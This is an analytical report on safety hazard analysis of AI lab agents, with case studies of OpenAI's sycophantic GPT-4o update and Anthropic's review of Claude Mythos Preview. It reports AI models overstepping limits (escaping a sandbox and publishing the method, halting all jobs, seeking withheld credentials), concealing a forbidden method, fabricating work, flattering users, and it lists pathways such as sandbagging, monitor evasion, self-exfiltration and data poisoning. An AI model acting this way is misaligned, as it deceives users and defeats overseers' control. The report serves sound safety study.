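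Similarly, the documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes and automatic security tests, but not who writes the rules these safeguards enforce. Code reviewers assess one change at a time, so if 50 changes each grant an agent one small, reasonable permission, the reviewers might approve all 50 without noticing that the agent can now reach almost everything.

The researchers also report that the safety officer may widen a model's use before the audit is finished, but that nobody is named who may narrow it again. Another row of the same table weakens this finding, because it has the safety officer making decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The public record does not give anyone the job of withdrawing a model that staff are already using, but that gap is already on the list of four.

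### One hazard followed to its causes

For STPA, the four-step method of tracing dangerous commands, the researchers defined six losses: intellectual property (L-1), ethical and safety standards (L-2), reputation (L-3), revenue or shareholder value (L-4), legal standing (L-5), and human control over the company's infrastructure or code (L-6). They focused on L-1 and L-6.

All six are losses to the company. If an agent's mistake killed someone outside it, the analysis would count the death only as damage to the company's reputation, finances or legal position. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. They treat society as a separate, higher-level system with its own losses, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. This is a defensible way to keep the diagram small, but a regulator would have to start from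 different losses and might well identify different hazards.

The analysis has eight hazards:

| | Hazard |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | The agent's work goes into use without an effective independent check |
| H-3 | Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person |
| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy |
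| H-5 | The agent is working on a problem beyond the range that the company has validated |
| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene |
| H-7 | The model influences the criteria, tools or data that people use to evaluate it |
| H-8 | Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback |

In the control structure, the safety team and a software engineer supervise the agent, and the agent changes the codebase. The structure has seven commands. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent can write code and run commands.

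The researchers use H-4 as their main example. A laboratory might set its alert thresholds and review rules for one model and then give its staff a more capable one. The safeguards would still work as before, but they would be suited to the model that was replaced.

The researchers derived three stages of requirements from each hazard. For H-4, the safeguards must match the model's abilities at all times. If the model's abilities exceed them anyway, the laboratory must notice and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work the existing ones cover. If harm has already occurred, the laboratory must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and keep it out of use until tests show the safeguards are adequate.

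One of the unsafe control actions they connect to H-4 is a stop command from the safety team that comes too late, after the agent has already produced something harmful. Four of their published loss scenarios explain how this could happen:

| Cause | How it could happen in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Slow procedure | An analyst sees the problem but has to wait for permission to stop the agent |
| Late feedback | The alert sits in a queue |
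| Too much feedback | The alert is one of hundreds, most of them harmless |
| Automatic spread | Other software has already picked up the harmful code when the command arrives |

These causes can combine. Suppose an agent finishes a change at 10:00, a colleague approves it at 10:10, and software deploys it at 10:15. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before a review of its internal coding agents' work, so at that speed an analyst would see the alert at 10:30. The analyst recognizes the danger at once but needs a manager's approval, which arrives at 11:15. By then the harmful code has been running for an hour, even though nothing failed and everyone followed the rules. That delay may be tolerable with a weak agent, but the same procedure may be too slow for a more capable one.

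The published links between commands and hazards are debatable. The researchers' table links the safety team's late stop command to H-1, H-2 and H-4, but not to H-6, the agent outpacing its overseers, which is the obvious match. The table links H-6 to only two unsafe actions, both by the agent, which are continuing to write code after someone has canceled the task and running commands outside its scope. A laboratory that used the table to look for causes of H-6 would find the agent's unsafe actions but not the laboratory's own slow procedures.

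### How safeguards can weaken when nothing fails

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, deals with ordinary variation in people's work. The analyst lists the activities that make up the work and describes what each one needs, what it produces and what regulates it. When one activity's output affects another, the two are coupled. The analyst then considers what would happen if several coupled activities were all near the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

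Carlucci and colleagues modeled six activities. A developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automatic tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team checks the agent's activity. In the background, one group supplies computing infrastructure and another sets the policies. The decision to accept code matters most because it depends on the developer's judgment, the agent's work, the policies and the monitoring. But the monitoring results may arrive only after that decision.

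The analysis produced four patterns. In the first, several safeguards weaken together. Managers grant exceptions to the permission rules, analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and deal with fewer false alarms. If reviewers have 40 hours a week for 200 changes, they can spend 12 minutes on each, but only six if agents double the number of changes.

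The combined effect can be much larger than any single one. Suppose a dangerous change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of such changes. One in 1,000 dangerous changes gets through. If each check misses 20% instead, 8 in 1,000 get through. If the shared pressures also make all three checks miss the same changes, the number could be as high as 200 in 1,000.

In the second pattern, the agent's behavior changes overnight when a laboratory introduces a new model, while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. This is one way H-4 can occur. The STPA analysis was poorly suited to finding it because none of its seven commands is the decision to introduce a new model, so the analysts never had to ask when that decision would be dangerous. FRAM could identify the pattern from a change in how one activity varies, without needing a command to analyze.

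In the third pattern, the agent's work gradually becomes the standard by which people judge it. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and reviewers also rely on that code and its tests to recognize what is normal. As the share of agent-written code and tests grows, any systematic bias in the agent's work becomes part of the baseline. Sun and colleagues' experiments give some support to the first half of this loop, since agents wrote worse code when similar code nearby was insecure. The experiments did not test whether reviewers' standards also change.

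The fourth pattern concerns the explanation that an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to check whether the code fits it, and may not assess the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues point out that giving reviewers more time would not solve this, because careful reviewers are influenced too. A laboratory could have reviewers form a view of the code before they see the explanation. Microsoft's advice to write approval requests from an agent's actual commands follows the same logic.

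All four patterns lead to hazards already on the STPA list. STPA's loss scenarios also include some of the same causes, such as people trusting an agent too much because it has done well so far. FRAM therefore added no new hazards, but it did add explanations of how the listed ones could develop over months without anyone giving a wrong command. The researchers discarded two other draft patterns. One was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other amounted to ordinary software quality control.

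#### What public documents cannot show

FRAM is meant for analysts who can watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. A policy may require a person to review every change, but only observation would show whether each review takes 12 minutes or one. The four patterns are therefore hypotheses, as the researchers acknowledge, and testing them would require a laboratory's internal records.

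The researchers suggest that a company could track the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions in force to the permission rules. They propose publishing only aggregate figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. Current rules generally do not require such figures. California and the EU require companies to describe their safety frameworks, but a description can stay accurate while the safeguards get weaker.

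Some of the companies' statements suggest that the records would be worth having. Carlucci and colleagues quote an April 2026 report in which Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

FRAM also has two assumptions that fit AI agents poorly. It normally treats technology as steady and people as variable, but an agent's output varies as much as a person's and comes much faster. The researchers dropped this assumption. The second, which is harder to drop, is that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behavior to the safeguards would not make the four patterns wrong, because none of them requires such an agent, but it would make the analysis incomplete. Calculations like the one about the three checks would also no longer apply, because they treat dangerous changes as accidents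 that do not depend on how good the checks are.

### Prompts for finding the causes of lost control

Barrett and colleagues allow for an AI system that works against its supervisors. Their framework is a set of prompts for STPA's last step, in which the analyst explains how a dangerous command could come about. The prompts serve roughly the same purpose as HAZOP's guide words. The analyst considers each part of a simple loop in which people control a process that includes AI.

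| Part of the loop | Possible causes of lost control |
|---|---|
| How people decide | Nobody has set limits, or the limits are outdated; people depend on the system too much to stop it; they drop a safeguard too early; they are too slow |
| What people believe about the AI | They are wrong about its goals or abilities, or about how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions |
| The process that includes the AI | The AI does not carry out a command, for example because it has other goals |
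| Commands and feedback | They are late, missing or false, or the AI does not accept that a command is genuine |

One of the less obvious prompts covers the case where an AI system refuses a command because it understands the designers' intentions better than the person giving the command does, and can see that obeying would be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues still count this as a way to lose control, even though the AI is right.

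Another prompt concerns safeguards that people abandon after a period without accidents. Suppose the company with the database agent requires two people to approve every deletion, then drops the second approval after six months without an accident. Even if the chance of an accident had been 5% every month, there would be about a 74% chance of six months without one (0.95 to the sixth power). The record is therefore weak evidence that the second approval is unnecessary, and there may have been no accidents because the second approval was preventing them.

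The researchers arranged their prompts so that they can be used in two directions. Someone responsible for a particular system can start from an unwanted effect and look up possible causes. A regulator can start from a property of AI, such as its ability to deceive, and see which effects that property could have.

The researchers tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. They found the framework straightforward to use, and many of the prompts applied. The trial shows that the prompts are usable, but not that they find real problems, because the researchers wrote both the prompts and the example, and the example contained no known failure for them to find. The researchers also did not compare their framework with alternatives, and state that no hazard analysis method can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

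The framework covers one basic loop while a system is in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that control other systems, the managers above the human operators, and AI that changes its own training. Several of these exist in Carlucci and colleagues' laboratory, where AI models monitor the agents and some agents share findings and code with each other. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, so they aren't independent endorsements of STPA.

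Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach could extend to AI far more capable than people, and say there can be no evidence on this yet. As an analogy in its favor, they note that analysts have applied STPA to organizations in which a chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know and can do far more than the executive. People, like AI models, are hard to see inside and may deceive their supervisors. But the researchers also note that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how far its deception can scale.

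If an AI were impossible to control, a diagram of people controlling it would be wrong. Barrett and colleagues reply that trying to draw the diagram could still help, because it might show the designers that they should not build the system. That would work only if the analysts noticed the problem, since an arrow labeled "shut down" looks the same whether or not the command would work.

### How well STPA finds real failures

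Both groups of researchers base much of their case on STPA's record in other industries. The best evidence of this kind would come from a blind test, in which analysts who do not know about a real failure try to find it from the design alone.

Google's experience is encouraging, but it was not such a test. In a pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a Google service. They found defects that had contributed to real problems. According to Google's account of the pilot, an analysis done in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this estimate in hindsight, after it had chosen to adopt the method.

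Google has since reported that its analyses take a matter of engineer-weeks each and have found hundreds of scenarios. It illustrates the method with an outage from 2021. Google limits how much computing capacity each of its internal services may use, and a program automatically lowers the limit for services that consistently use less. That year, the program received a far too low figure for one critical service and calculated a new limit below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that the reduction was pending. After the delay, the limit dropped and the service failed.

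In STPA's terms, the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks before any loss occurred. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated limits and much less to the information it received, and they report finding the same imbalance in many other systems. This supports Carlucci and colleagues' emphasis on feedback, since information from a laboratory's monitoring team can also arrive too late. But Google does not report how many of its scenarios were false alarms, or how many later outages its analyses missed. Without those figures, readers can't judge STPA's accuracy from the "hundreds of scenarios" it produced.

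The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the electricity industry, compared STPA with FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and a fifth method for use on the digital systems that control nuclear plants. The project manager, Ray Torok, said at a hearing recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) that engineers at the member companies had found traditional failure analysis less effective than they wanted for digital equipment.

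One reason is that analysts using FMEA spend much of their time on failures that don't affect safety. Torok guessed that starting from the unwanted outcome instead could shrink a 1,000-page FMEA to perhaps 100 pages. Torok also told the committee that software with faults can be safe if the rest of the plant keeps those faults from doing harm, and that software can be dangerous even without faults if someone specified the wrong behavior. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, agreed with at least the first point, saying that every piece of delivered code he had seen contained errors but the systems had worked anyway.

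EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital hazards, and engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees. The experience with the AI laboratory fits EPRI's conclusion, because each method found something that the others had not made clear. The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, claims that STPA identifies a "superset" of the causes that other techniques find. The FRAM pattern about introducing a new model is a small counterexample to this claim, at least for STPA as Carlucci and colleagues applied it.

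Two other cases, summarized in HyungJun Kim's slides on STPA for subsea equipment, favor the broader claim. In the first, two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defense system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. In the second, Japan's space agency, JAXA, tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and identified everything in the existing fault tree as well as additional hazards. But the missile team started after other analysts had finished, so that case shows what STPA added, not what it would have missed on its own.

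The strongest evidence is still the blind comparison at the fertilizer plant, where STPA found a problem that the HAZOP had missed. Leveson reports that both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP did not adequately cover missing automation logic, missing feedback and conflicting commands. She says a common weakness of other published comparisons is that experienced HAZOP teams competed with STPA beginners, often on very simple systems.

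Independence is a problem throughout, because the people with the best results often had a stake in them. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, was on EPRI's team at the 2013 hearing and is also listed as a co-author of the fertilizer plant study. That does not invalidate the results, and a new method needs experts to apply it properly. The Finnish research center VTT also examined STPA alongside FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP for nuclear control systems in 2014, but its work was a review with a brief comparison, which is weaker evidence than a blind search for a known failure.

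### Different analysts, different lists

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would probably have produced a different control structure and different hazards. They see this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make an analyst's judgments visible so that others can check them.

In 2025, Mylius applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company and identified 18 hazards, compared with eight in the later study by Carlucci and colleagues. The examples Mylius gives are things the agent does, such as sending sensitive data outside the company, while most of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards are conditions in the organization, such as safeguards that no longer fit. Part of the difference comes from purpose, since Mylius was studying code theft, but a manager would still get a different idea of what to fix depending on which list they read.

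Even one team can model the same laboratory in two ways. Carlucci and colleagues' STECA model has 15 people, teams and machines that give commands, including the executive who can approve an AI model before its audit is complete. Their STPA model has only three and omits the executive, because they deliberately simplified it to keep the analysis manageable. So they could not use STPA to examine the executive's decisions.

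Choosing how much detail to put in a control structure takes practice. When Google trained its staff in STPA, it found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, and that choosing the level of abstraction was a major difficulty. Participants made a solid start but needed experience and help from experts. AI companies that adopt STPA may therefore get poor results at first.

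This also makes STPA's record harder to judge. Leveson is probably right that beginners have made the method look worse than it is in some comparisons. But if supporters attribute every poor result to the analysts and every good one to the method, no comparison could count against it. A laboratory could run a fairer test on its own coding agents by fixing the required level of training in advance and having several teams analyze the same system separately. Hazards that only one team found would show how much the list of hazards depends on who writes it, and the laboratory could check them against its own incident records.

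## The flattering GPT-4o update that passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The update passed because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had published instructions against it ten weeks before the update, so a more imaginative search for hazards would not have helped.

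### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

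OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025), is short and attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), goes through the release process check by check. It also reports that the model did worse than flatter people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

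The rollback did not remove the hazard. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's improvements in math, science and coding.

### What each check showed

OpenAI had several kinds of checks for an update like this one.

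| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert spot checks | Staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
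| A/B test | A small share of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also tests the most capable new models for its tracked risk categories, such as cyberattacks, but sycophancy is not one of them.

Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat the return rate as an important measure.

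The two accounts of the spot checks differ. OpenAI says its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, the warning was specific enough to test.

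OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good figures. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

### A known hazard without a test

The February 12 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines on how its models should behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise. In one example, a user asks for opinions on a haiku without the traditional number of syllables, and a reply that praises the poem without mentioning this counts as a violation.

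An example like that could easily be turned into a test. A team could collect a few hundred flawed poems, essays and business plans, show them to the old and new versions, and count how often each version pointed out the flaw. This kind of test was not new, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made them part of the release process, so its release checks did not test for sycophancy, even though the hazard was known.

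OpenAI arguably misjudged the severity of sycophancy as well. Before April 2025, a failed safety test could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it reviewed personality less formally than the recognized safety risks. OpenAI acknowledges that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Praising a bad haiku does little damage, but the same tendency could be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

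Evidence on the severity is mixed. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases involve several versions over many months, so they can't be attributed to an update that lasted a few days. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 1,500 people in which a moderately sycophantic chatbot did not push people toward more extreme choices. It brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Most of this benefit disappeared when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic. The tasks were mainly economic decisions, such as how to invest money, and an average over 1,500 people is weak evidence about the few who are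 most vulnerable.

### The proposed cause

The flattery probably came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

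An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points from the primary signal and 5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If its share drops to 60%, the honest reply scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. The change in weights is enough to make training favor flattery, even though each signal still gives both replies the same points.

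The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company suspects that in combination they made the model more flattering. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the causes.

Later research supports parts of the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments about AI replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the better of two replies, the margin was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. The margin for such claims was slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse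 values, from annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena votes are probably the closest of the three to thumbs-up data, although the researchers did not train a model on any of the collections.

OpenAI had seen individual cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when they placed a short profile of the user before the question. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so the effect of real memories may differ.

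If OpenAI's explanation is right, the A/B test was a poor check on this particular fault because it shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether the training had gone well.

Users in the A/B test may have preferred the new version for its other changes rather than its flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

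### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if the A/B figures look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce small updates too, along with their known limitations.

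The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong, and the second would have made that decision easier. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 and 0.040 for the two main GPT-5 models. In early trials with real users, the faster of the two gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

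OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to fix the fault, but a model can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so part of the improvement in the first set of figures may be superficial. The trials are better evidence because they used real conversations.

OpenAI's reviews have since expanded. In May 2025, emotional reliance was still not part of the release process, but by October it had its own evaluation set in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. However, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, covers mental health, emotional reliance and factual errors but has no sycophancy score.

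That report also describes a decision much like the one in April 2025. One of the new models did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, where the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI launched the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. This decision was more defensible than the 2025 one because the trials checked for harm and not just for whether people liked the model, though a limited trial can easily miss a rare harm.

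The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models are still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight current models over five messages, for example by insisting on a claim without offering new evidence. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations. GPT-6 Astra was among the best at 27%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst. The researchers selected scenarios likely to cause failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

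Of the failures that the researchers' automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. A release test that stops after one reply would miss most of them, and a fixed script can't include objections to what the model has just written.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model cold or dismissive. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3%. But in a separate set of conversations about people's feelings and choices, it was cold or dismissive in 16% of them, up from 1%. A prompt that asked for warmth as well as firmness lowered the failure rate to 8% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

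It is harder to say whether the industry as a whole has improved. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, which score flattery rather than count arguments. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and criticized the field for not checking whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A developer can compare versions of its own models on one fixed test, but comparing scores across studies is risky.

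### When a tester says that something feels off

In April 2025, only OpenAI's spot checks, which it calls "vibe checks", picked up the problem. The blogger Simon Willison joked that these checks were more evidence that the whole industry "runs on 'vibes'". OpenAI's mistake was to weigh the testers' impressions against figures that had little to do with them.

A good result counts against a warning only if the result would probably have been worse had the warning been right. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers have noticed real sycophancy. Suppose also that users would prefer the new version with a probability of 80% if it is sycophantic and 60% if it isn't. After a good A/B result, the chance of sycophancy is

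(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66, or about 36%.

With these invented numbers, the good result should make the reviewer slightly more worried. The automated evaluations didn't test for sycophancy, so their good scores should have left the estimate roughly unchanged.

When a tester has a bad feeling about a new version, a company can pause the launch for a few days to ask the testers which replies bothered them, write down the suspected fault and build a small test that could show it. If the new version does no worse than the old one on that test, the launch can go ahead. The company can't cancel a launch over every bad feeling, since every new version feels different to people used to the old one. How long a pause is worthwhile depends on how often such warnings turn out to be right, which a company can learn by keeping a record of them.

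## Anthropic's alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours so that specialists could look for signs of misalignment before the rest of the staff began using it. The model was far more capable than the company's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, particularly at programming and at finding and exploiting security holes. The specialists found no reason to stop, and wide internal use began on February 24. By early April, the staff had seen a few dozen significant incidents, and the review had not revealed the most worrying kind of behavior.

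Anthropic then gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity and published a system card with the test results and a separate risk analysis written under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The risk analysis rates the risk from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### One day of checks

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore work as agents in the company's own systems without a separate review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the new procedure. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model, and the company's coding agents could not run on it. Meanwhile, a team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks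 in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model puts the new one into invented situations, and a variant in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested;
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards or was hiding dangerous abilities;
- a measurement of how much it could work out without writing down any reasoning;
- a replay of a week of real requests from the company's coding tools, under monitoring;
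- a review of its recent behavior in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block.

The team found no evidence of "coherent misaligned goals", meaning unwanted aims that a model pursues across many situations. The model refused to steal the weights or the keys even under pressure. Less reassuringly, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without alerting a monitor, and at working things out without writing its reasoning down. It also made up steps it had not carried out, and sometimes submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

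Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse check for the most acute risks and acknowledges its limits. The reviewers were most concerned about long autonomous sessions, but they did not test enough of them, partly because the auditing model has trouble simulating very long ones. A small group of testers is safer than a large one, but it gives the model less varied work than the whole company would. The deadline also encouraged people to look for blatant faults. Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise for future models and to rehearse the tests on an earlier version first.

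Rare faults are hard to find in a day. The automated audit in the full assessment, which Anthropic published in April, had 2,300 sessions. If a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, there is only about a one-in-five chance that it would appear in any of those 2,300.

### Incidents after the review

In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs across the company despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched for login credentials that the staff had deliberately withheld.

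In a few cases, the model hid what it had done. In one, it came across the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It then worked out its own answer, and its written reasoning included a plan to keep that answer from being suspiciously accurate. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none involved the final version.

Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company had seen loosely similar behavior in training, where the model sometimes cheated to earn a reward, but could not tell how this would carry over to real work. Reckless shortcuts were therefore mainly an untested hazard. Anthropic also misrated the hazard, since it says it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

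All the severe incidents involved early versions of the model. Anthropic responded by adding training exercises that penalize destructive workarounds and unauthorized access. It made these exercises different from its alignment tests so that the model would not simply learn to pass those tests. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

### Five sources of misalignment

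Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has most of the parts of a hazard analysis. It starts with causes, listing five ways training could accidentally produce a misaligned model.

| Source | How it arises | Would it show in the later training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment | Training rewards a bad behavior, and the model repeats it in similar situations | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Training rewards one bad behavior, and the model develops different ones elsewhere | Yes |
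| Pretraining misalignment | The model picks up a bad behavior from the text it first learned from, and later training does not remove it | No |
| Proxy misalignment | Each training example looks harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides its misaligned reasoning and produces harmless-looking data on purpose | No |

Anthropic considers direct and emergent misalignment especially likely in current models, and it screens the training data for both. In a test, the software that does a main part of this screening caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheating methods. The company expects pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe, because the resulting behavior is unlikely to be strategic or consistent.

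Anthropic attributes the reckless shortcuts in these incidents mainly to accidental misgeneralization, which is how it defines proxy misalignment, although it thinks rewarded cheating may have contributed. Proxy misalignment therefore probably caused the most worrying behavior anyone observed, even though Anthropic had rated it as a less severe source. The ranking may still be right, since none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, but screening the training data more thoroughly would probably not have prevented them.

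### Six risk pathways

The next part of the analysis lists six risk pathways. In engineering terms, these are hazards rather than losses. An unauthorized copy of the model running inside the company does no harm by itself, but it could make a later catastrophe more likely. For each pathway, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates how much reassurance each one gives.

| Pathway | Factors rated "moderate" | Factors rated "weak" |
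|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor work) across safety research | The model is unlikely to try; staff do not rely on its work unchecked | Monitoring; training that rewards good work |
| Undermining selected safety research | The model is unlikely to try; monitoring | Staff do not rely on its work unchecked |
| Leaving hidden weaknesses in code for future misaligned models | The model is unlikely to try; monitoring; other security | None |
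| Poisoning the training data of future models | The model is unlikely to try | Data review and monitoring; better safeguards in future |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating on its own | The model is unlikely to try; limited harm if it succeeded | Monitoring; security around the weights |
| Running a lasting unauthorized copy of itself inside the company | The model is unlikely to use such a copy for harm | The model is unlikely to try; monitoring; checks on computing use |

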